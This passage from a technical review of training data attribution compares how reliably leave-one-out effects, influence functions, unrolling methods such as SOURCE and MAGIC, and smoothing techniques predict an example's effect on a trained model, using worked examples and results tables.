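- the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along the straight line between the two networks, beyond what their own losses would give;
- the same barrier after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's, since two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order;
- the difference between their internal activations on the same images.

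Changing the initial weights by 0.01 per cent of their size reliably led to a large barrier between the two trained networks, and even changing a single weight was enough. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, and the activations differed too, so the two networks had probably learned different functions, although their test accuracies were similar.

The change to a single weight was smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces. So fixing the seed does not guarantee the same model unless the computation is also deterministic.

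This sensitivity fell quickly. When Kwok and colleagues made the same changes 0.5 per cent of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller, and after the halfway point only changes of 10 per cent left any barrier. In their standard run of 25,000 steps, 0.5 per cent is 125 steps, when the network has trained on about a third of the images once. Whether removing an image disturbs training during its most sensitive period therefore depends partly on where the image falls in the data order.

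Neither the distance between the runs nor the barrier grew exponentially, as the distance would have if every step had widened it by the same factor. The formula for d_t helps explain how the runs begin to separate, but not how far apart they end up.

Fine-tuning was usually more stable, at least by the barrier measure. Kwok and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. With the longest pre-training, an early change of 0.001 per cent left the two networks' parameters 39.4 apart, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. There was no barrier in either case, so the networks stayed in one region of low loss despite the distance between them.

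More pre-training did not always make training more stable. BERT models fine-tuned on two language tasks had the largest barriers when they started from the last pre-training checkpoint, and OLMo-1B, a larger language model, also became less stable in some cases.

### Leave-one-out effects from different runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether leave-one-out effects agree between runs. They trained a small network to tell zeros from ones in 1,000 MNIST images, or As from Bs in about 800 images from CoMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. For each of 200 test images, they measured the effect of removing each training image. Then they changed only the initial parameters, the data order or the batch size, and measured the effects again. They did the same for several influence scores.

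The table shows the average correlation between the two sets of results, with MNIST first and CoMNIST second.

| Measure | New initial parameters | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.01 |
| Influence function | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.07, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.82 |
| Cosine of final gradients | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.97, 0.97 |

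Leave-one-out effects from one training run barely predict those from another. When the initial parameters changed, the 10 per cent of images with the largest effects overlapped between runs by 19 per cent on MNIST and 12 per cent on CoMNIST, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance.

The gradient cosine varies far less between training runs than the effect it is supposed to predict. It may mostly reflect how similar two images are, which changes little between runs. In a separate test, the most stable scores were the worst at finding poisoned examples, which an attacker plants in the training data to change the model's behaviour.

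K and Søgaard recommend judging scores by how well they detect poisoned examples instead of by leave-one-out effects, and averaging each score over several trained models. Averaged TracIn was the best method on both of their datasets. The right answer is known in a detection test, but attackers choose poisoned examples for their effect, so success at finding them is weaker evidence about how well the scores work on ordinary examples.

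Removing an example can have a consistent effect even when the correlation between runs is near zero, but measuring that effect can take many retraining runs. Suppose each measured effect is the sum of a part that is the same in every run and a part that varies independently between runs. The correlation between two runs is then the consistent part's share of the variance. At 0.043, the unrounded MNIST figure for new initial parameters, the varying part has about 22 times the variance of the consistent part. By the earlier formula for retraining noise, with λ = 22, the average over about 95 runs would correlate at 0.9 with the true average effect. For CoMNIST, where the correlation is 0.008, reaching 0.9 would take about 530 runs. These figures are rough because small correlations are hard to measure accurately.

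Evaluating an attribution method takes less work. Vary and colleagues train two models with different seeds on each subset of the data, estimate the variance due to the seed from the differences between the two, and correct the LDS for it. On CIFAR-10, this removed much of the bias that remained after averaging over 20 seeds. The correction improves the estimate of how good a method is overall, but does not recover the effect of any particular example.

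### How often an effect stands out from the noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treat the trained model as a random draw, so that an example's effect has a mean and a variance. To test every pair of training and test images, they used only 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10. For each removal, they collected 50 models trained with the example and 50 trained without it, taking the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then tested whether the mean effect differed from zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the true mean were zero, so a low value is evidence that the effect is not just due to randomness in training.

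With a two-layer network, the average p-values for leave-one-out effects were as follows.

| What varied between runs | MNIST, three classes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the data | 0.025 | 0.487 |

Varying the initial parameters caused more noise than varying the data order. In the easiest case, with 150 images and fixed initial parameters, most images had a detectable effect. Detectable effects were rare in the other experiments, though most had some.

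These p-values are better for comparing conditions than for counting real effects. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, so an average of 0.692 is suspiciously high. One likely reason is that the test compares every model trained with the example to every model trained without it. This adds the differences between starting points to the noise, even though both groups used the same starting points. The test also treats all 2,500 comparisons as independent, which lowers the p-values.

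Larger models were noisier. When only the data order varied on MNIST, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one, then to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA. More training data first increased the noise and then reduced it, but by then the effects had become very small.

Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for pairs whose effect is large compared with its variation. Finding those pairs normally takes repeated training, but attribution scores may help to find them with less computation. In the MNIST experiment they report in detail, the average scores of the methods they tested did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effect, although for most methods the spread of the scores between runs correlated with the spread of the true effect. The scores could therefore help to identify stable pairs even if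 they are poor estimates of the effect itself.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the model trains on rollouts, the answers it generates itself. Changing one training example can therefore change the data that come later, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a model three times with identical settings, and the model scored 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on how strongly it had acquired a certain behaviour. Gradients also gave inconsistent evidence about which rollouts mattered. After a correction for the answers' fluency, the gradient's direction separated the rollouts better than chance in two of the three runs, and its length did so in a different two. In one run, generating new answers from the same checkpoint lowered the direction score's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

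### An example with opposite effects in two runs

Removing an example can also have an effect that is large in every run but small on average. For example, suppose a model gives a photo the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ for "plane", where x₁ is 1 if the photo shows sky and x₂ is 1 if it shows wings. Most training photos show planes in flight, with both features and a target of 1. Example i is an ambiguous photo that shows sky but no clear wings, with a target of 0.5. The query photo shows a plane in a hangar, with wings but no sky.

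Half the runs start at (0.5, −0.5) and half at (−0.5, 0.5). Without example i, every gradient has equal entries, so training raises both parameters by the same amount until they add up to 1. With example i, the only parameters that fit all the photos are (0.5, 0.5).

| Starting parameters | Final parameters without i | Query's score without i | Query's score with i | Effect of i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
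| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the ambiguous photo, the model relies entirely on sky in half of the runs and entirely on wings in the rest. Including the photo changes the query's score by half a point in every run, up in half of them and down in the others, so the average effect is zero.

"What did this example do?" can therefore mean at least three things:

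- What was its effect in this exact run? In the table, the answer is +0.5 or −0.5.
- What is its average effect over all the runs that could have happened? Here it is zero.
- How does it change the whole distribution of trained models? Without the photo, the query's score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With it, the score is always 0.5.

Someone investigating a particular deployed model usually wants to know the effect of removing the example in the run that produced it. This effect is well defined once we fix the starting weights, the data order and how to handle the gap the example leaves in its batch. But if a rounding difference early in training can lead to a different model, even an exact answer may be of little use for predicting the effect in other runs. Someone choosing data for the next model needs the average effect across runs, or the distribution if they also care whether repeated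 runs behave alike.

### Distributional attribution

Mlodozeniec and colleagues define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distribution of a model's output after training on all the data and the distribution after training without that example. There are several ways to measure this difference. Mean influence compares the averages, and variance influence compares the spreads. Wasserstein influence is the minimum distance the outputs would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance. In the plane example, the mean influence is 0, removing the photo raises the variance from 0 to 0.25, and the Wasserstein influence is 0.5.

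Something similar happened with small networks trained to fit a curve. Removing the data point with the largest Wasserstein influence hardly changed the average prediction, but it made the predictions vary much more between runs.

They also ranked 20 random subsets of the training data by mean, Wasserstein and variance influence. The subsets' positions in the mean and Wasserstein rankings differed by a total of 27 places for a regression task on concrete strength and 32 for MNIST. Two unrelated rankings of 20 items would differ by about 133 places on average. The mean and variance rankings differed by 130 and 106 places, so they had little in common. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since variances are hard to estimate from a limited number of runs.

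On the concrete task, they also tested whether unrolling, an attribution method that differentiates through every later training step, can predict the effect of removing one example. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for single runs but approached 0.9 for averages over hundreds of seeds, even though the runs with and without the example used different seeds. The result supports their view that leave-one-out experiments often fail because they use too few runs, at least for a small network on a small dataset.

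Their main theoretical result concerns the influence function. Averaged over the choice of batch, with n training examples, the formula for d_t, the shift in the parameters per unit of extra weight on example i, becomes

d_{t+1} ≈ d_t − η (H d_t + g_i/n)

As the parameters approach a local minimum, H and g_i stop changing, and d_t settles where H d = −g_i/n. Solving for d gives −H⁻¹g_i/n, the influence function's formula. With small steps, the shift left by earlier gradients eventually disappears in directions with positive curvature, so using only the example's final gradient is correct in those directions if the run is long enough.

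Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this for SGD without assuming convexity. The influence function can then turn a sample of models trained on all the data into an approximate sample of models trained without the example. In a poster on the same work, they report that using distributional influence to choose which data to remove worked better for vision transformers than fixing all the randomness.

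The theorem still has demanding conditions. The run must converge to a local minimum, with a learning rate that falls at a suitable speed, and the example's gradient at that minimum must have no component in the flat directions. In those directions, later training does not erase the effect of the early steps, and the formula does not determine the shift. This leftover part was tiny in the experiments. On the concrete task, the influence function's predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 with unrolling late in training. Language models usually stop training well before they reach a minimum, so the result may describe them less well.

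The theorem also applies only to small changes in an example's weight, and removing the example may not be a small change. In the plane example, the finished model fits the ambiguous photo exactly, so g_i is zero and the influence function predicts no effect in either run. That prediction is correct as long as the photo keeps some of its weight. Even at 1 per cent of the original weight, long enough training would still end at (0.5, 0.5). Removing the photo completely leaves a flat direction, so where the run ends depends on the starting parameters.

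### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to trace a model's behaviour did not train the model. They may have only its final weights, without the checkpoints or the means to repeat the training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that people in this position should ask how sensitive the finished model is to an example, rather than how much the example contributed.

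To measure this sensitivity, they propose training two copies of the model further from its final parameters, one on all the data and the other on all the data except example i, and averaging the difference between their outputs on the query over many data orders. The copy trained on all the data is necessary because most models have not converged, so further training changes their outputs even if nothing is removed.

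Wei and colleagues compared this measure with eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a sentiment task, averaging it over 100 data orders. Averaging brought the measured sensitivities closer to the gradient-based scores in every case, and 10 or 20 orders gave most of the improvement. The plain dot product of gradients was among the closest at first but became less accurate with further training. Several influence function methods lost less accuracy over time but never matched the dot product's best results. Agreement was considerably lower on the image and text data than on the tabular data.

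Many of these scores use only gradients and curvature at the final parameters, so it is fairer to expect them to estimate sensitivity than the effect of retraining from scratch. But sensitivity and the effect of retraining can be very different. In the plane example, the finished model with parameters (0.5, 0.5) already fits all the photos except the ambiguous one. Training it further without that photo changes nothing, so its sensitivity to the photo is zero. Leaving the photo out from the start, however, would have changed the query's score by half a point.

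## Following an example's effect through every later training step

Scores computed from a finished model can miss an example's effect earlier in training. Unrolling avoids this by taking each per-example gradient at the step where training used it, then calculating how every later step changed the resulting shift in the parameters. The name comes from writing out the whole run, update by update, as one long formula, which is then differentiated. The result is still a first-order estimate, so it can be badly wrong over a long run.

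### The SGD-influence formula

Suppose plain SGD uses example i in step s. Leaving i out of that one update shifts the parameters by η_s g_i(θ_s), or by 1/b of that with mini-batches of b examples.

This shift then develops like the displacement d_t in the discussion of TracIn. Every later step multiplies it by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of that step's loss. If the run ends with parameters θ_T, the loss on the query changes by about

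g_q(θ_T) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) η_s g_i(θ_s)

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced this measure, called SGD-influence, in 2019. A positive value means the example helped. If training uses the example several times, its SGD-influence is the sum of the values for each use.

The two gradients come from different points in training, and the matrices between them account for the steps that separate those points. Applying the matrices to g_i carries the shift in the parameters forward to the end of the run. They can instead be applied to g_q, which gives the gradient of the final query loss with respect to the parameters at step s.

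With one parameter, each matrix is the number 1 − ηa, where a is the curvature. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1, the example's gradient is −2 when training uses it, and the query's gradient is −1 at the end. Leaving the example out lowers the parameter by 0.2, which would raise the query's loss by 0.2 if training stopped there. The table shows the predicted change in the query's loss after more training at various curvatures.

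| Curvature | Factor per step | After 19 more steps | After 20 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 21 | −1.1 | −1.22 | 1.35 |

Later steps erase the effect in a steep direction, preserve it in a flat one, and amplify it where the curvature is negative. In the last row, the curvature is just above the stability threshold of 2/η, so whether the example helps or harms depends on whether training stops after an even or an odd number of steps. A run at the edge of stability can behave much like this along its steepest directions.

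Exact unrolling needs the parameters from every training step and a calculation with the Hessian at each one. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly by then had 300,000 parameters. For larger models, some researchers had unrolled only the last epoch, which leaves out an example's effect in earlier epochs.

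### SOURCE: replacing stretches of the run by averages

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, reduces the computation by dividing the training run into a few segments and treating the gradients and Hessians within each one as varying around a fixed average. It estimates these averages from a handful of checkpoints.

Consider a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g for example i. A shift that already exists when the segment begins goes through K nearly identical factors, so the segment multiplies it by about exp(−ηKH). The example also causes new shifts during the segment. Those from late steps have little time to fade, while those from early steps fade more. Adding them up gives a geometric series, whose sum for a dataset of n examples is

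(1/n) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

Along a direction with curvature σ, this multiplies the example's gradient by (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, apart from the factor 1/n. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and K = 1,000 steps, this multiplier has the following values.

| Curvature σ | SOURCE's multiplier | Influence function without damping | Share of the effect left after another 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
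| 0.01 | 63 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 10,000 | 99% |

SOURCE agrees with the influence function in steep directions, but in flat ones the multiplier cannot exceed ηK, which is 100 here, because the run is too short to move the parameters any further. A damped influence function behaves in much the same way if the damping is 1/(ηK), or 0.01 here. This gives a reason for damping and a suggested value, whereas in most applications people just pick a number.

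SOURCE can also handle training in stages. To score an example from pre-training, it computes the shift at the end of that stage and then multiplies it by the fading factor for fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the two stages.

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on eight tasks, using at most six checkpoints and usually two or three segments. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than TracIn, TRAK and the influence function on every task. Its advantage was largest for models that had stopped training early or had trained in two stages. In those cases, SOURCE with one model usually scored higher than the other methods averaged over ten models. When every method used ten models, SOURCE had the highest score on every task except CIFAR-10.

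These tests removed half of the training data and averaged over at least five retrainings with new random choices, so they measure average effects. That suits SOURCE, which ignores where in a segment the example appeared. Its main weakness is that it averages gradients within each segment, so a gradient that reverses there can average to nearly zero. Using more segments would help but would take more computation. Another limitation is that SOURCE approximates the Hessian using only the Gauss–Newton part, which has no negative curvature, so in its calculations an effect can fade or persist but never grow.

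### MAGIC: computing the derivative exactly

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these averages. They fix the starting parameters, the data order and all other random choices to predict how one specific model would have turned out with different data, rather than what a new run would do on average. They give each training example a weight that multiplies its loss, where 1 is normal training and 0 is removal, and compute the exact derivative of the final query loss with respect to each weight.

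The calculation works backwards through the run:

1. Train the model, saving enough checkpoints to reconstruct any step exactly.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters.
3. Reconstruct the state just before the last update, and differentiate that update with respect to the weights of the examples in its batch. This gives each example's contribution through that step.
4. Differentiate the same update with respect to the state before it. This gives the sensitivity of the final query loss to that earlier state.
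5. Repeat the last two operations for every earlier step, and add up each example's contributions.

The state includes the optimiser's running averages as well as the parameters, so the same procedure works for SGD and Adam.

Memory had been the main obstacle. According to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, standard automatic differentiation would have to store terabytes of intermediate results even for a small MNIST model. Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and retrains from them to recover the rest. It splits the run into k segments, splits each of those into k more, and so on, discarding states once it has used them. For a run of 1,024 steps with k = 32, this takes about as much computation as three training runs and requires storing tens of states.

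With a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, while the best earlier method reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC reached 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss. Its accuracy fell as the share of data removed grew towards 20 per cent, as expected of a linear approximation.

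This test differs from the one used to evaluate SOURCE because it fixes the random choices. Fixing them removes the retraining noise that lowers other LDS values. It also means that the test measures how well a method predicts the effect in one run, which the earlier methods were not designed to estimate. Like any LDS, it checks sums of scores, here over 500 images, rather than individual scores.

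In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), Chen, Golubovic, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test over ten seeds. The average LDS was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the images removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent removed. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages of simple stories, the LDS was above 0.99 with either 1 or 5 per cent of the passages removed.

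The whole backward calculation has to run again for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. One CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on a single GPU. That is much faster than TRAK, but TRAK's compute barely rises with more queries. Chen and colleagues reduce the computation by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can return any weighted sum of the scores for many queries, and a few well-chosen sums can be used to estimate all the individual scores. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 queries, their best method reached an LDS of 0.45, about half the full calculation's score.

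### Why training has to be smooth

In the plane example, the derivative did not capture the effect of completely removing the ambiguous photo. Following every training step exactly does not avoid this problem.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, which starts at −0.1. The first step uses example i, whose gradient is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.25, this moves w to 0.1. All later steps train on the rest of the data, whose loss is w⁴/4 − w²/2. This loss has two equally low minima, at w = −1 and w = 1, and a local maximum between them at 0. Without example i, w would still be at −0.1, on the other side of the maximum.

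| Later steps | w with i | w without i | Predicted effect of removal on w | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 9 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.87 | −1.25 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.004 | −2.00 |

The prediction uses the correct gradient and Hessian at every step. The predicted effect grows near the ridge, where the curvature is negative, and shrinks to almost nothing in the valley, where the curvature is positive. But the example determined which valley the run ended in. With long enough training, any example weight above one half leads to w = 1, and any below it leads to w = −1. The derivative at an example weight of 1 is correctly close to zero, but it does not measure that jump.

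MAGIC therefore requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights change the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in a data weight should then roughly double the change in the output. Engstrom and colleagues check something similar by training three times, with no change to the data, a small change, and twice that change. They then test whether each parameter moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third. Their measure is 1 if all parameters do and −1 if none do, and parameters that move more count more.

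Ordinary training often fails this requirement, to the point where the computed derivatives are infinite. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues found several changes that made training smoother:

- larger batches;
- a wider network;
- batch normalisation before each activation function instead of after it;
- a smaller scale for the network's final outputs.

Accuracy fell only slightly, and the smoothest versions were still close to the best. However, the experiment changed the pixels of 1,000 training images, not the weights of examples, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of removing examples.

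The documentation for an open-source implementation, Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, also recommends clipping large gradients and tuning weight decay, and says that many of these measures amount to controlling spikes in the training loss. Adam needs a separate change because it divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and the derivative of a square root grows without limit near zero. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore add a small constant under the root.

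As a simpler workaround, they also suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then leave out the data used in those steps, even though Kwok and colleagues found that training is most sensitive to small changes at the very start.

All these measures must be in place before training begins. Anyone who wants to explain an existing model whose training was not smooth would have to train a smoother one and hope that the same examples mattered in both.

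### Matching the optimiser, and the errors that remain

Deng and colleagues compare unrolled scores with the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which is the effect of dropping an example from a single update. They find that some of the error comes from mismatches between the formula and the actual training procedure, some from approximations in the formula, and a small remainder from rounding and hardware.

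The largest mismatch they address is in the optimiser. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. Leaving out an example changes both averages, which carry the change into later steps even if the parameters have hardly moved. The corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the parameters and both averages together. It takes about three times as much computation as SGD-influence.

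The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10⁻⁶ | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
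| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The correction helps in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the small networks with plain SGD instead, SGD-influence worked better, so the advantage comes from matching the formula to the optimiser.

The learning rate matters even more. Although the MNIST runs lasted only 78 steps, the corrected scores were barely informative at 10⁻³, an ordinary setting for Adam. They were most accurate at 10⁻⁶, when training hardly changed the model. Adam moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so the whole run shifted each one by less than about 0.0001.

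Longer runs also made the scores worse. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the training passages, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. Within a single MNIST run, the scores ranked the examples in the last few batches almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to linearisation, but some of it probably has other causes. Their method approximates the Hessian from per-example gradients, and for larger models it also drops many of the parameters. Linearisation error should disappear as the learning rate falls, but for a convolutional network trained with SGD, the correlation stayed at about 0.6 as the rate fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. These results therefore do not test an exact derivative like MAGIC's.

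They also derive an estimate of each example's error that needs no retraining. It grows with the square of the shift that the example causes, added up over the remaining steps. On MNIST, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use it to decide which scores to distrust.

The errors suggest looking only a few steps ahead when choosing training data. On MNIST, the best horizon was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. But a horizon can also be too short. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used exact derivatives to learn weights for training examples. They got good results when they differentiated through a whole run, or through a tenth or a twentieth of one, but significantly worse results when they cut the segments to about a single step. A single step shows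 an example's immediate effect, but not how later training builds on it or erases it.

### A language model learning arithmetic

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) tests MAGIC on language models with 86 and 152 million parameters while they learn a new skill from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic arithmetic of four kinds: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal procedures and short pieces of code. The training problems included some that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The researchers kept 200 add-then-multiply problems for testing, and the larger model eventually solved all of them.

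They scored blocks of 512 tokens over short windows. Each window started from a saved checkpoint and covered 100 more training steps on new text. To check the scores, 48 times per window they removed a random 1 per cent of the blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint in the same order. These are the results for the larger model.

| Start of the window | Test problems solved at that point | Median LDS |
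|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The dot product of gradients at each window's first checkpoint had an LDS near zero, and its scores for individual blocks had almost nothing in common with MAGIC's. It still ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which looks sensible.

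Each window was a separate continuation of training, not part of the original run. It used batches of 512 blocks, whereas the larger model's main run used 64, and it trained on text that the main run had not yet reached. The scores therefore explain how the 100 extra steps changed the loss, but not how the model reached the checkpoint.

The block scores also don't carry over to other continuations. When the researchers trained on identical blocks but changed the batch size, optimiser or damping, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was between −0.01 and 0.09. Between different seeds it was at most 0.08, and the top 5 per cent of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. An accurate score for a block in one run can therefore be useless for predicting that block's effect in another.

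The pattern across data families was much more stable. While the skill was developing, worked examples and single facts were about two to three times as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the data overall, and almost equally over-represented among the most harmful 5 per cent. Their effects were large in both directions, and the average effect of a block was close to zero.

To find out which families the model needed, the researchers removed each one completely and trained for eight epochs. The model solved none of the test problems without worked examples, compared with 148 after random removal. It solved 126 without single facts, 139 without code and 144 without verbal procedures. The families rank in the same order in the helpful 5 per cent, although four families would match by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also have the same format as the test, so part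 of their importance may come from format rather than arithmetic.

MAGIC failed over longer windows. For the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, 44.7 per cent of the block scores were infinite or undefined, because the sensitivity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. A value that starts at 1 and grows at that rate exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent after roughly 20,000 steps.

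The researchers then limited the size of this sensitivity during the backward pass, which left the trained model unchanged. All the scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each value came from only 12 subsets, too few to distinguish it from zero. More damping in the optimiser did not solve the problem either. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ under Adam's square root worked for short windows, but with 10⁻⁴ the model no longer learned any arithmetic.

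Limiting the sensitivity also means that the scores for the full run are no longer exact derivatives, so the 400-step window is better evidence of how well exact derivatives predict the effect of removing data. Growth of half a per cent per step only multiplies the sensitivity by about seven over 400 steps, so overflow is unlikely to explain why the derivative still failed to predict the effect of removing 1 per cent of the blocks. An exact derivative can therefore predict removal badly even over a short stretch of training. The CIFAR-10 run on which MAGIC reached 0.96 was longer, at 600 steps, but Ilyas and Engstrom had chosen its settings to make training smooth. The number of steps alone is not enough to judge whether a score is reliable, and the only direct check is to retrain without some of the data.

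## Averaging over nearby parameters and over separately trained models

First-order estimates fail partly because they rely on slopes at a single setting of the parameters. Smoothing averages a quantity over many nearby settings, which makes the result less sensitive to small irregularities in the loss. Researchers also average attribution scores over separately trained models, but that can change what the score measures.

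### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

The best-known smoothing methods were developed for a different problem, that of finding which parts of an input matter to a model's output. For an image classifier, a common method is to map the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, but these maps tend to be speckled. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their gradient maps. The noise level is usually 10 to 20 per cent of the signal.

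In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) applied the noise to the network's weights instead. Their method multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the map, and averages the maps from several such networks. They recommended enough noise for the classifier to lose about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance, and found that ten noisy networks were enough.

To test the maps, they pasted handwritten digits onto photographs, so that they knew which pixels should matter.

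| Method | Highlights the digit | Matches the pixels' effect on the output | Changes under small input changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| Both together | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

Smoothing made the maps much steadier, but it hardly improved their agreement with what the pixels actually did.

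SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad attribute predictions to input features, not training data. NoiseGrad's weight noise can be applied directly to training data attribution, because a per-example gradient also depends on the weights and can be averaged over the same noisy networks. SmoothGrad's input noise is less suited to this. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, used input noise to find which pixels of a training image make that image influential. They differentiated an influence score with respect to the training image's pixels and averaged the result over 50 noisy copies. This makes the pixel map less noisy, but the influence score still comes from a single setting of the parameters.

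### What averaging does to a per-example gradient

Let δ be a random move of the parameters whose entries are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

average of g_i(θ + δ) = ∇ [average of L_i(θ + δ)]

The averaged gradient is therefore the exact gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the original loss around that point. (This does not quite hold for NoiseGrad's multiplicative noise, because the size of that noise changes with the weight.)

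The small ReLU network from earlier shows how averaging over nearby parameters affects a kink. Its output is v·relu(u·x), with v = 1, x = 10 and a target of 1. The table compares the gradient for u with its average over Gaussian noise in u (σ = 0.05).

| u | Gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0 | −2.7 |
| 0.01 | −9 | −3.3 |
| 0.05 | −5 | −3.0 |
| 0.11 | 1 | 1.2 |

Between u = −0.01 and u = 0.01, the hidden unit switches on and the gradient jumps from 0 to −9, while the averaged gradient changes only from −2.7 to −3.3. Between u = 0.05 and u = 0.11, however, the network overshoots its target and both gradients change sign.

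This second result is general. To first order, the gradient at θ + δ is g_i + H_i δ, and H_i δ averages to zero because δ does. If the loss is quadratic, the averaged gradient exactly equals the ordinary gradient, so it changes by the same H_i Δ when training moves the parameters by Δ. Smoothing removes kinks and some of the higher-order fluctuation, but not the steady change during training. A gradient that is stale after 40 steps will usually still be stale after smoothing, unless the noise is wide enough to cover the distance the parameters move in those steps.

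For the same reason, averaging over noisy copies of one checkpoint does not cancel the oscillation at the edge of stability. If the checkpoint is at one end of a swing, the noisy copies are centred there too. Evaluating the loss at the midpoint between two consecutive steps, as Fong and Yang did, works better.

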